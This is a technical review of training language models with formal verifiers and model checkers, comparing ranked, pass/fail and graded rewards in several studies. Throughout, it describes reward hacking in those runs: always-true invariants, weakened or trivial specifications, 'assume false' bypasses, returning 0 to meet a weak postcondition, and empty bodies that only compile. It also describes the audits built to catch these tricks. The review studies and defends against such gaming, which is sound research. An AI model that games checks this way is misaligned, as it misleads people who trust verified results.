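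They ran controllers from before and after training in Carla, a driving simulator, and recorded how often each rule held. The rates rose for every rule they reported, which they took as confirmation of the formal results. But they reported only the first five rules, the same five that a stationary car satisfies, so the rates could have risen because the model learned to drive better or because it learned to stop more often.

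None of the 15 rules requires the car to carry out the instruction. They apply unchanged to every task, so the right-turn controller that satisfied them all would get the same score if the instruction were "turn left" and the traffic model stayed the same. Yang and colleagues do show rules that require a turn, outside the 15. A diagram gives "eventually turn right" as a possible rule, and their sample code includes a rule that the car must turn left again and again. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), which uses NuSMV to evaluate plans without training a model, does express the desired outcome as "eventually the goal".

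Johnson's "can be reached" clauses could help here, depending on where they are placed. Adding "the car can make the requested turn" as a sixteenth rule would still leave the stationary car with 12 out of 16, or 75%. If the clause were put inside the conditional rules, as in Johnson's coffee machine, the car would fail each of those rules. The clause would also have to change with the instruction, because a car asked to turn left doesn't need to be able to turn right. The LTL rule "eventually turn left" would be too strict, because a careful driver would fail it if pedestrians never stopped crossing.

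### What a ranking leaves out

DPO's loss doesn't include the number of rules each answer satisfies, so it treats a pair whose answers satisfy 15 and 14 rules the same as a pair with 15 and 5. All pairs have the same weight early in training. Later, a pair's weight depends only on how much the model already favors the answer that satisfies more rules.

Suppose the model writes three answers to one prompt, and training uses all three possible pairs. The middle answer wins one pair and loses the other, so in the first update the two effects on its probability cancel. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares each score with the group's mean, would treat it differently according to its count:

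| Rules satisfied by the three answers | Middle answer under ranked pairs | Middle answer's advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 14, 5 | no net change | +0.59 |
| 15, 6, 5 | no net change | −0.59 |

A ranking also discards the number of rules each answer satisfies. If one answer satisfies 4 of 15 rules and the other satisfies 3, training raises the probability of the first relative to the second as much as it would if the first had satisfied all 15.

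The counts measure driving quality only roughly, because the rules overlap, so discarding the size of a difference between them loses less than it otherwise would. Turning right on red into the path of a car from the left breaks rules 5, 9 and 11. Driving straight at a pedestrian on a green light breaks only rule 14, provided the car stops at some later point. The two-rule gap between these answers reflects how often the list repeats a hazard. Ranking still uses the count to decide the winner, so the answer that endangers the pedestrian would win.

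### Later training on model-checker results

Few researchers have trained language models on the results of model checkers since then. Ma and colleagues describe even the related work on rewards from program verifiers as "newer and thinner" than other training on automatic checks.

Some of the 2023 team then replaced the ranking with a pass/fail filter. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), Yang, Ward and colleagues had a model write short robot programs and trained it only on those that satisfied every rule. With 100 examples and three rules, the chance that a program complied rose by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. Including one worked example in the prompt, without any training, worked about as well.

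The filter keeps a program that only stops the car out of the training data, because one of the three rules forbids stopping at a stop sign when no car or pedestrian is near. A count would give that program two points out of three. But a program that issues no commands satisfies all three rules. The rules for the indoor robot and the robot dog, on which the team tested the trained model, only forbid actions, so an idle robot satisfies those too. The average improvement of 30 percent on these robots therefore shows greater compliance with the rules, but is little evidence of whether the robots completed their tasks.

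*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) returned to a graded score but left the model's parameters unchanged. Instead, a language model rewrites the prompt, guided by the share of 15 rules that a plan violates. The study also retested the 2023 ranking method. On driving tasks, rank-trained models satisfied 97.8% of the rules, compared with 86% for the rewritten prompts. On an outdoor robot, both methods scored 90%. On an indoor delivery robot and a robot arm, the rank-trained model fell to 63% and 75%, while the prompts scored 88% and 85%. The comparison somewhat favours the prompts, because they included the new robots' rules. Still, the drop suggests that ranking taught the model specific driving rules more than a general habit of respecting constraints.

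Chip designers use temporal properties called assertions, such as "an acknowledgement follows every request within three clock cycles". In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate English descriptions into assertions. A bounded model checker, which examines runs only up to a fixed length, compares each generated assertion with a reference. An equivalent assertion scores 1, a weaker one 0.6, and a stronger one 0.4. Taken at face value, this scale gives 0.6 to an assertion that is always true, since every reference implies it.

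In the main method, these scores only select and weight the examples on which the model imitates a larger teacher, so they do not directly reward weak assertions. The student outperformed all the other models compared on two benchmarks, including its teacher. On one benchmark, its accuracy on liveness assertions was 11.4 percentage points higher than the teacher's, although the checker cannot evaluate liveness. Much of the gain must therefore have come from other parts of the training. In a separate control, Zou and colleagues used the scale as a direct reward for GRPO. With this reward, an always-true assertion could receive the highest advantage in a group if no attempt in that group is equivalent to the reference.

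Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) addressed that loophole in *TLA-Prover*. Their 20-billion-parameter model writes system descriptions in the language TLA+, which are tested with the model checker TLC. The model writes both the system and its invariant, a statement that must hold in every reachable state, so it could pass every time by choosing the invariant "true". To prevent this, the researchers change the invariant slightly and run TLC again. If a counter ranges from 0 to N, for example, changing the invariant to "the count is between 1 and N" must make the check fail. The invariant "true" doesn't fail in this way, so it loses the credit.

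Training starts from broken descriptions, which the model tries to repair. It earns 0.1 for making a description parse, a further 0.3 for passing TLC and a further 0.6 for passing the altered-invariant test. GRPO had stalled when every attempt failed, and repair gave the attempts a better chance of reaching different levels. The team also trained a version with DPO, which used only the ranking of these levels. On 30 new problems, the results were as follows:

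| Model | Passed TLC | Also passed the altered-invariant test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 |
| After imitating good examples | 4 | 4 |
| Then trained on rankings (DPO) | 7 | 6 |
| Then trained on graded scores (GRPO) | 9 | 9 |

The test caught one always-true invariant, from the DPO version. Spencer and colleagues conclude that their method rules out this form of gaming, but they trained no model on TLC's verdict alone, so the table does not show how common such invariants would have been without the test. Trivial systems can also pass. For example, a system with one variable that stays at 0, and the invariant "the variable equals 0", passes both checks, because changing "equals" to "does not equal" produces a violation. The reward does not check whether the system matches the one in the English request. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant can pass while missing a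 protocol's interesting behaviour. Most of their model's successful answers follow one template, a small system whose invariant gives the permitted range of a variable.

Graded scores beat rankings here by three problems out of 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. Grading was also not the only difference between the two versions, since the DPO version trained on 343 fixed pairs of complete answers, while the GRPO version trained on repairs and received new verdicts from TLC throughout. Spencer and colleagues attribute the gap to both the new verdicts and the graded reward. Isolating the effect of grading would require running GRPO twice on the same repairs, once with the graded levels and once with only their order.

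## Graded against pass/fail verifier rewards in reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues compared a graded verifier score with the verifier's pass/fail verdict as rewards in GRPO training. The graded score worked far better for training a model to write a program together with its proof, but barely better for training it to write the proof alone.

The model, Alibaba's open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and works as an agent with up to 20 turns per task. It can run the verifier and read the errors, run its program on an input, and submit several answers, with only the best one counting. In the *proof-only task*, it receives a correct program with its specification and adds the loop invariants and other annotations that the verifier needs. In the *full task*, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the annotations. The main comparison uses DafnyBench,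 a collection of nearly 800 human-written Dafny programs. Ma and colleagues held out 124 full tasks and 129 proof-only tasks for evaluation.

### The obligation ratio

The graded score starts from the verifier's list of failures. For each category *c* of proof obligation, let *N*<sub>c</sub> be the number of obligations in the task and *e*<sub>c</sub> the number of failures of that kind in a submission. The share proved, *r*<sub>c</sub>, and the obligation ratio Ω are

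$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c - e_c)}{N_c}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where the sums cover only the categories that occur in the task. A program that does not compile gets 0. The weights *w*<sub>c</sub> differ between the two tasks:

| Task | Postconditions | Preconditions | Run-time safety | Loop invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
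| Proof-only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppose a full task has four postconditions and four safety obligations, such as array accesses that must stay within bounds. An attempt that leaves two postconditions and one safety obligation unproved has met half of the first group and three quarters of the second. Its ratio is (0.5 + 0.375)/1.5, or 0.58.

The weights reduce the credit for easy obligations. In a task with all five categories, an attempt that proves everything except the postconditions gets 0.6 with these weights, but would get 0.8 with equal weights. Ma and colleagues found that with equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about the same as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

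They also fix the counts *N*<sub>c</sub> before the model starts, by running the verifier on the task as the model will receive it (without program bodies, in the full task) and recording which obligations fail. If they counted the obligations in the submitted program instead, a model could raise its score by adding obligations that are easy to prove. A program that fails its only postcondition but contains nine loop invariants that are just "true" would then have proved nine of its ten obligations. With fixed counts, those invariants add nothing to the score.

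Fixed counts do not protect the score against false invariants. When an invariant fails, Dafny reports the failure but still assumes the invariant when it checks the code after the loop, so a false invariant can "prove" a postcondition. In a full task the bodies are missing at the start, so there may be no loops, and therefore no invariant obligations, to count. The failed invariant then does not lower the score.

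In one of the episodes that Ma and colleagues print, the graded score ranked a wrong program above a correct one. The task was to find the first pair of numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first attempt searched inwards from both ends, which works only on sorted arrays. The verifier rejected its loop invariants in four places but reported no failed postcondition, and the obligation ratio was 1.0. The third attempt correctly tried every pair but had no invariants, and its ratio was 0.67. If no attempt in a group had reached a full proof, GRPO would have favoured the wrong program.

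The ratio can also reach its maximum before the proof is complete, after which it no longer helps the model. In another task, the model had to prove that a program correctly decides whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The missing step was to tell Dafny that the first *i* elements are the whole array when *i* equals its length. In one episode, the model found this step on its fourth turn. In another, it reached a ratio of 1.0 on its second turn, then tried variations until its turns ran out because it could not tell from the score which one came closest. Ma and colleagues call running out of turns in this way the most common failure of a trained model.

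### Hidden probes

A specification states what a program must achieve but not the intermediate facts its proof needs. For the proof-only task, Ma and colleagues test for some of these facts with *hidden probes*, taken from a reference proof that the model never sees. In the list program from the first section, for example, the reference proof would contain the invariant that *m* is at least as large as every element before position *i*. The probe is an assertion of this invariant at the start of the loop, which the verifier must prove from the model's own invariants. A model that had written only that *i* stays within the list would fail.

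Inserting the statement as another loop invariant would not work. The verifier may assume all of a loop's invariants while checking that each one is preserved, so the probe could be used in its own proof. When Ma and colleagues tried this with deliberately empty invariants, the programs passed most of the probes. When they used separate assertions instead, the pass rate fell to about a third of that.

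They also discard probes that the verifier can prove without any annotations, which removes about two thirds of the probes on DafnyBench and leaves most tasks with none. The full task has no probes, so its large gain does not come from probes, except perhaps through a helper model that Ma and colleagues trained on the proof-only task.

### Penalties and the bonus for a full proof

A model can cheat a verifier by changing the specification or telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. In Dafny, "assume false" makes the verifier accept everything that follows. *Re:Form* (2025) found that models exploit weak specifications when they can choose their own. Ma and colleagues therefore run an integrity audit on every submission. One check compares each clause of the specification with the original, ignoring layout and comments. The other looks for assumptions, unproved lemmas and similar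 constructs that were not in the original program.

A submission's full score is the obligation ratio, minus 1 for an altered specification, minus 3 for an unproved assumption, plus 2 for a complete proof. An episode with no submission gets −1.5.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
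| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or less |

The printed formula gives the bonus to a program that verifies with its "proof intact", which could be read to include one that verifies only because the model weakened the specification. Such a program would score between 1 and 2, above any partial proof of the original specification. The appendix rules this out by treating a submission that fails either check as if the verifier had rejected it. A printed episode confirms that the code does this. The model submitted an almost empty program without the required specification, and the verifier accepted it, but it received no bonus. Its obligation ratio was 0.4, so it scored 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.

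The bonus favours attempts at a complete proof. In the earlier example of a cautious and a bold approach, suppose the cautious one always earns 0.8 and the bold one earns 0.2 when it fails. Without the bonus, the bold approach must succeed more than 75% of the time to earn a higher average reward than the cautious one. With the bonus, that threshold falls to about 21%. A bold approach that succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.44 without the bonus and 1.04 with it.

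At the start of training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. By the end, almost none of the largest model's submissions failed. Some of these failures were not attempts to cheat, because in the proof-only task the audit also rejects harmless changes to the code, such as rewriting one kind of loop as another. The check for assumptions relies on a list of forbidden constructs for each language, so it can miss any that are missing from the list.

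### The comparison on DafnyBench

The table gives the share of evaluation tasks in which the final submission passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Proof-only task | Full task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass/fail verifier reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded verifier reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In the full task, the graded version solved 116 of 124 tasks and the pass/fail version solved 88. The untrained model solved 82, so pass/fail training added only six. In the proof-only task, the graded version solved 99 of 129 tasks and the pass/fail version solved 97.

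These figures count only complete proofs, so partial credit cannot inflate them. Tan's validation results are average staged rewards, which can rise without any additional complete proofs. Imitation did worse than no training, but it is a weak baseline for judging rewards because the model learned to write a finished proof in a single turn and was then evaluated on working with a verifier over many turns.

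In the full task, both versions had help from a second model, which Ma and colleagues had trained on the proof-only task and then frozen. This helper rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the higher of the two scores counted for the episode. The pass/fail version's helper was trained on pass/fail rewards, so the two versions differed in their helpers as well as their rewards. But the helper cannot explain the gap, since a graded version with no helper still solved 88.7% of the tasks.

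The penalties are harder to separate from the partial credit. The pass/fail reward gives 0 both to an attempt that alters the specification and to one that fails without altering it, while the graded reward scores the first lower. A model trained with the graded reward could therefore learn to leave the specification alone even from groups in which every attempt failed. The result supports the whole graded reward over the pass/fail one, but does not show how much of the improvement came from counting obligations. The penalties are unlikely to be the main cause, because they also applied in the proof-only task, where grading made almost no difference.

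Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, which provide no training signal under a pass/fail reward. This is plausible but incomplete. The untrained model solved about two thirds of both kinds of task, so if these groups were the whole explanation, grading should have helped with both. One possibility is that partial credit steers the model towards writing programs that are easier to prove, which it cannot do when the program is supplied. Another is that the hardest proofs depend on a single insight that the obligation ratio does not reward, as in the episode that stayed at a ratio of 1.0. Ma and colleagues do not test either idea.

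The gap of 28 tasks is too large to be explained by which programs happened to be in the evaluation set. It could still be partly due to luck in training, because Ma and colleagues report only one run for each reward. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of computing time, as each took about a week on 32 graphics processors. They also evaluated the model on the held-out tasks every five training steps and reported the best of more than twenty noisy results, which is likely to be somewhat too high. They chose the best checkpoint of the pass/fail run in the same way, so the large gap should remain despite this bias, but the difference of two tasks in the proof-only comparison means very little.

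How well the graded score worked also depended on the training algorithm. Ma and colleagues first tried the older kind of method, in which a second model predicts the reward. The training reward rose, but the share of held-out programs that verified fell. The second model had learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to predict, but mostly not the obligation ratio, a problem that GRPO did not have.

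Ma and colleagues did not check whether the accepted programs did what the specifications' writers intended. The audit's failure rate covers only two kinds of cheating, and the reward already punishes both.

### Smaller models and other languages

Ma and colleagues also trained four smaller models on the graded reward. The table shows the success rates on DafnyBench before and after training.

| Parameters | Proof-only task | Full task |
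|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 10.5% → 22.6% | 13.9% → 27.0% |
| 4 billion | 26.6% → 51.6% | 43.4% → 52.5% |
| 8 billion | 38.7% → 53.2% | 43.4% → 53.3% |
| 14 billion | 36.3% → 51.6% | 41.8% → 50.0% |
| 35 billion | 67.4% → 76.7% | 66.1% → 93.5% |

Every model improved, but those with 4 to 14 billion parameters all ended up solving just over half of the tasks. According to Ma and colleagues, these models wrote correct invariants but ran out of turns before completing the proof. The largest model improved three times as much on the full task as the other models with at least 4 billion parameters. Only the largest model was also trained with pass/fail rewards, so the evidence that grading beats pass/fail comes from a single model.

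The biggest change during training was in how the model responded to failure. It recovered from a failed first submission 38% of the time early in the full-task run and 54% of the time late in the run. It also solved more tasks at the first attempt, and its answers became much shorter.

To test whether these skills carry over, Ma and colleagues ran the 35-billion-parameter models on verified versions of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises not used in training. Success on the full task rose from 67.9% to 92.4% in Dafny, from 40.7% to 54.4% in Nagini and from 17.2% to 36.6% in Verus. The Verus result is the most striking because the model was trained only on Dafny, with no Verus or Rust in this training. Gains on the proof-only task were smaller, and the Verus gain, from 9.5% to 13.1%, could easily be chance.

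Some of the gain came from learning to use the environment. The untrained model submitted nothing in 2% to 13% of these episodes, while the trained models always made a submission. On the full task in Nagini, the untrained model submitted nothing in 11% of episodes, which could account for a good part of the 13.7-point improvement. A model trained on pass/fail rewards might also have learned to submit, but Ma and colleagues give no transfer results for one.

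### Models of real software

DafnyBench programs are mostly short exercises. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for the 500 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which are closer to ordinary programming work. Both papers have the same first author.

A verifier cannot process a large Python project directly, so each task in the benchmark contains a small separate program that models the behaviour the bug report is about. Unproved statements called axioms describe the existing functions that the fix relies on. The proof covers only this small program and depends on the axioms being true. Ma, Mikek and colleagues could not prove that the program matches the real code, but they compared each reference program with the project's code on at least 100,000 generated inputs and had language models search for differences.

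The graded reward raised the success rate on this benchmark's full task from 56.3% to 100%. The model could have achieved a perfect score without understanding every bug, because some of the specifications are weak. One covers a bug in a web framework, which did unnecessary database work when a programmer renamed a data model without changing the name of its table. The specification requires only that the list of database operations be empty if the table name stays the same and non-empty if it changes. This rules out the reported bug but does not require the renaming to work, so a program that returned a single meaningless operation for every changed name would pass.

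In the proof-only task, success rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. Ma and colleagues call this their clearest evidence that partial credit allows a model to learn when almost none of its proofs verify. The evidence would be stronger with a pass/fail run for comparison. If every task had a 3.1% chance of success, about 22% of groups of eight attempts would still contain at least one complete proof. The true figure was probably lower, because the successes were probably concentrated in a few easy tasks, but a model trained on pass/fail rewards would still have had some successes to learn from.

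Partial credit is not always enough. With the same graded reward, none of the four smaller models, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ever solved more than 3.4% of the proof-only tasks in this benchmark, and all were at 0% when training ended.

### Repairing the repository

In their last experiment, Ma and colleagues asked the model to fix the actual bug as well. Each submission contained a verified model program and a patch for the project's code. The program received the usual verifier score, and the patch was scored with the project's own tests, which the agent never saw. Ma and colleagues added 3 points to the graded test score described in the first section if the patch fixed all the failing tests and broke nothing. They made this bonus larger than the one for a full proof because the model could already complete most of the proofs. With equal bonuses, differences in the proofs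 would have dominated the comparison within each group.

The 109 bugs kept for evaluation gave these results:

| | Bugs fixed | Model programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| With the helper model | 59.6% → 72.5% | 76.1% → 88.1% |
| Without the helper model | 62.4% → 68.8% | 84.4% → 89.9% |

The second figure in each pair is the best of eight evaluations. With the helper, the share of bugs fixed rose fairly steadily and was highest at the end, so the improvement is probably real. Without it, the share rose and then fell back to 63.3%, and the overall trend was no different from chance. The repairs improved only in the run with the helper, even though the helper writes only proof annotations and never changes the patch. The helper may have left the agent more turns to spend on the repair, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could also be an accident.

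These results give little support to replacing tests. Tests judged the patches in both training and evaluation because no proof covered the real code. In the last evaluation of the run with the helper, the model program verified for 95 bugs and the patch passed the tests for 79, so for at least 16 bugs the agent had a valid proof but a patch that failed the tests. Ma and colleagues did not train a version on the tests alone, so they cannot tell whether the verifier's part of the reward improved the repairs.

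The tests are not a reliable measure of correctness either. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fix the same 500 bugs without further training, its patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of them. They then had a language model look for extra tests that the official fix passed and the new patch failed. It found such tests for almost a third of the passing patches, which lowered the share of bugs with a passing patch to 58.2%. Some of the patches that failed may have differed from the official fix in ways that the bug report left open. Still, the true share of correct repairs in the training experiment could be well below 72.5%.

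The same study suggests that a good formal specification can help a model even without any training. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed about 95% of the bugs, as judged by the hidden tests, when it received the benchmark's specification and a verifier before it started. It fixed 88.2% when told only which functions and files to change. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. The benchmark's specification helped mostly by telling the model what the repair should achieve.

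But the language model that wrote this benchmark's specifications could see the official fix and the hidden tests, and it adjusted each specification until a program that satisfied it should pass those tests. A developer with a new bug has neither the fix nor the tests. The formal part of the reward in the repository experiment therefore also depended on existing tests and an existing fix.

### Other comparisons of dense and sparse rewards

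Work on mathematical theorem proving supports combining partial credit with a separate reward for success. A proof in the proof assistant Lean consists of commands called tactics, each of which Lean checks. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, compared rewards for complete proofs, for individual tactics, and for both. The model improved slowly and levelled off early when rewarded only for complete proofs. Rewards for tactics alone gave it plenty of feedback but no overall goal, and it settled too soon on a poor strategy. Combining the two worked best. This is the closest parallel from another team to the DafnyBench result, and it suggests that partial credit would have done worse without the bonus for a full proof.

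Using partial credit only when every attempt fails also keeps it from competing with success. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tests this on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker compares the final answer with the correct one. If a group has both right and wrong attempts, the method uses only the checker's verdict. If all attempts are wrong, it uses a learned model's scores for the individual steps. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one dataset, and a full pass through the training data with ordinary GRPO reduced this only to 39.9%. Adding the step scores raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one.

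The same rule would work with the obligation ratio instead of the learned scores, but in a group with no successes, the program with false invariants would still have scored higher than the correct one.

Partial credit helps little if it measures something other than progress towards the goal. *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Skopin and Kotelnikov, 2026) trained two small models on short Python exercises. Its "verification feedback" came from unit tests and from Ruff, a tool that looks for style problems and likely mistakes without running the program. With Ruff's warnings as the only reward, the models tended to write shorter programs with fewer warnings, but did not reliably solve more exercises. A reward that combined the warnings with the tests raised the success rate by up to 13 percentage points.

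Grading can also help without a formal verifier. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, reward a program for partial success on its tests and add a reward for the overall outcome, much as Ma and colleagues do with proof obligations. Their method outperformed existing ones for training models to write code. Graded tests might therefore have produced some of the graded score's 22.5-point advantage on DafnyBench. Because DafnyBench programs can be run as well as verified, a third version of the experiment could train a model on the share of tests passed and judge it with the same verifier. The best evidence so far shows that graded formal rewards can beat pass/fail formal rewards, but it doesn't show whether they beat test-based rewards.

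## Training runs in which the formal score was gamed

Tan's MIT thesis, completed in May 2026, describes a training run in which a model raised its formal score more than twentyfold, partly by finding easy ways to satisfy the specifications. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its tasks came from a Dafny version of APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Each task included an English description, a formal specification and a method with an empty body to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation.

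The reward had three levels:

- 1.0 for a program that compiled and verified with its specification intact
- 0.1 for a program that compiled with its specification intact but did not verify
- 0 for everything else, including any program that altered the specification or switched off the verifier

Training used a variant of GRPO with groups of eight attempts. The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. By the end of the run it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had risen to 0.752, which suggests some overfitting.

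Tan's abstract gives the rise as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these are average rewards and not pass rates. If a share *v* of the programs verified and a share *c* only compiled, the average reward is

$$R = v + 0.1\,c$$

The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so *v* lies between (*R* − 0.1)/0.9 and *R*. At the peak reward of 0.581, Dafny therefore verified between 53% and 58% of the programs, and credit for compiling contributed at most 0.047. Most of the reward came from programs that Dafny had proved correct, but the problem was in the properties it had proved about them.

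### Returning zero and calling the answer

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative. The model wrote a program that returned 0. Dafny correctly accepted the program, although it did nothing to solve the exercise.

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides *a* and *b*. Its specification defined a helper function that computed *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's value. The model called the function and returned its value. Tan classes both cases as specification hacking, although the cowbell program is wrong and the farm program gives the right answer for every permitted input. A programmer who found such a function in a project would be right to call it. In training, however, this is harmful because the model earns a full reward for a task that teaches it almost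 nothing about writing algorithms.

In Dafny, a developer can partly prevent leaked answers by declaring the helper as ghost code, which specifications may use but compiled programs may not call. The model could still copy the formula, since the task displays it.

Tan also saw the model settle on templates that compiled but failed verification, which earned 0.1 each. Over the run, its programs became shorter, and its answer to a given task changed less and less between successive checkpoints.

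These findings don't show how much of the 0.581 came from exploitation. Tan inspected programs for only the five validation tasks that the training software had logged, less than 2% of the validation set, and describes the inspection as diagnostic, not exhaustive. Even if the five were a random sample and the model had exploited all of them, the true share of exploited tasks could be as low as 55%. The thesis's conclusion that much of the progress was specification hacking is plausible, but the five tasks alone cannot establish it.

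The safeguard against cheating could not have stopped either exploit. It compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals, ignoring spacing, and looked for commands such as "assume false", but both programs left the specification unchanged. The check may also have had a gap that nobody used. As Tan describes it, the check did not compare the definitions of the predicates mentioned in those conditions. If the model could edit those definitions, it could make the predicate "valid input" false for every input. Any program would then verify, because no permitted inputs would remain.

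### Filtering the tasks

Tan next tried to remove the exploitable tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from eight sources on 0-to-3 scales for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, or 49%.

The filter kept a smaller share of tasks from APPS, the source of the first run's tasks, than from any other source. It kept only 196 of 677 (29%), compared with 58% for the other sources combined. This suggests that the first run offered many easy rewards, and it is stronger evidence than the five logged tasks. It is still indirect, because the filter also dropped tasks that were merely too easy, and the language model that rated the tasks may have misjudged some of them.

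A new run trained on 919 of the surviving tasks and used the other 230 for evaluation. The average reward on the evaluation tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150, when the run ended. The reward on the training tasks fell over the same period, from 0.197 to 0.090.

The abstract and the chapter's summary table present the final 0.097 as a pass rate of 9.7%. If compiling still earned 0.1, a model would get almost exactly this score when all its programs compiled and none verified. Tan does not restate the reward for this run, but a later table labels the figure a staged reward, which suggests that compiling still earned partial credit. TheSCORE itself also suggests this. With one program per task, 0.097 is not a possible pass rate, because 22 verified programs out of 230 would give 0.096 and 23 would give 0.100. The averages of 0.003 and 0.247 are impossible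 as pass rates for the same reason.

The following shares are therefore an inference. They assume that compiling earned 0.1 and that no outcome had a negative reward.

| Run and checkpoint | Average reward | Share of programs that verified |
|---|---|---|
| First run, before training | 0.022 | 0% to 2.2% |
| First run, best | 0.581 | 53% to 58% |
| First run, final | 0.539 | 49% to 54% |
| Filtered run, before training | 0.003 | 0% |
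| Filtered run, best | 0.247 | 16% to 25% |
| Filtered run, final | 0.097 | 0% to 9.7% |

The final average is consistent with 22 verified programs and 3 that only compiled, but also with no verified programs and 223 that compiled. Either way, the model's success rate at producing proofs fell from at least 16% to less than 10% in the last 30 steps. Training and evaluation rewards both ended close to 0.1, as they would if the model had drifted towards code that merely compiles. As the section on theory explained, GRPO can cause this drift because it magnifies small credits in groups with no success. But the same averages could come from a model that had started to write mostly broken programs and a few good ones. A count of the programs that compiled would show which happened, but the thesis doesn't give one for this run.

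Tan interprets the lower rewards as a stricter and more honest signal. That fairly describes the tasks, but the fall from 0.581 does not measure how much of the first score came from exploitation, because the filtered run used different tasks from more sources and required answers in a new format. A more direct test would have been to run the first model on the APPS tasks that remained after filtering.

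### Four attempts with feedback

In a third experiment, the model could try each filtered task up to four times. After a failure, it received its last program and the verifier's error messages. A proof on the first attempt earned 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so a proof on the fourth earned about 0.42. A program that compiled but wasn't proved still earned 0.1. Altering the specification or bypassing the verifier now carried a penalty of 0.5.

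The pass rate, the share of evaluation tasks verified within four attempts, rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end, with a peak of 32.5%. The abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is an average reward for single attempts. The two figures also come from different models, an older one with 7 billion parameters and a newer one with 30 billion, and from different training methods and software. Tan acknowledges most of these confounds and says that the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. The rise from 5.4% is a better measure of the effect of training.

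The extra attempts produced few proofs. Of 320 logged validation episodes, 87 ended in a proof on the first attempt and only 3 in a proof after a failure. The model had mainly learned to write better first drafts. Much of the early progress was in formatting. About 70% of the model's answers did not follow the required format at the start, but almost all did by the end. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose from 1% or 2% to about 10%.

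One of the rare repairs involved a program that finds the largest element of an array. The model's loop invariant was too weak for Dafny to prove the postcondition. On the fourth attempt, the model split the invariant into two facts: the current maximum occurs in the part of the array already searched, and nothing in that part exceeds it. Dafny could then prove the postcondition.

More often, the model gave up. In a task about finding a common data type, its first attempt was a serious loop with an invariant that Dafny could not establish. Its second was an empty body, which compiled and so earned the same reward. Over half of the training episodes that began with a failure collapsed in this way. Partial credit may have encouraged this by rewarding a nearly complete proof no more than an empty body, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the third and fourth attempts at this task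 did not even compile.

### When the model writes the specification

In Tan's experiments, the specification came with the task. A model that writes its own specification can score well much more easily by writing a weaker one. *Re:Form* reports this problem in models trained to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants to existing Dafny programs, given only the code. The models first imitated 3,000 examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained with GRPO on 4,500 more programs.

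The first version of the reward gave credit for compiling and for passing the verifier. The models responded by leaving out clauses that were hard to prove and adding clauses that were true of any program. One specification stated that "abc" equals "abc" and that 11 is greater than 10. Another stated that, for every item in a list, either the item was a number or "true" was true.

The team then added a reward for strength, which a specification earns if Dafny can prove two things about it:

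1. It allows every input that the reference specification allows.
2. On those inputs, its postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

In the list task, correct code would verify against a specification with only the upper bound, but that specification would not earn the strength reward because it does not imply membership.

The table compares the two versions for the smallest and largest models, tested on 512 programs that they had not seen.

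| Parameters | Training | Specification verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Imitation only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Reward for verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Added reward for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion | Imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Reward for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | Added reward for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

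Under the reward for verifying, the smallest model had the highest pass rate of the five sizes tested. Its pass rate had risen by 59 percentage points, but the share of its specifications that matched or exceeded the reference had risen by less than 3. Nearly all the new passes therefore came from specifications that were weaker than the reference, or at least not provably as strong. The strength reward lowered every model's pass rate but produced more useful specifications in every case, so a developer who looked only at pass rates would have chosen the wrong reward.

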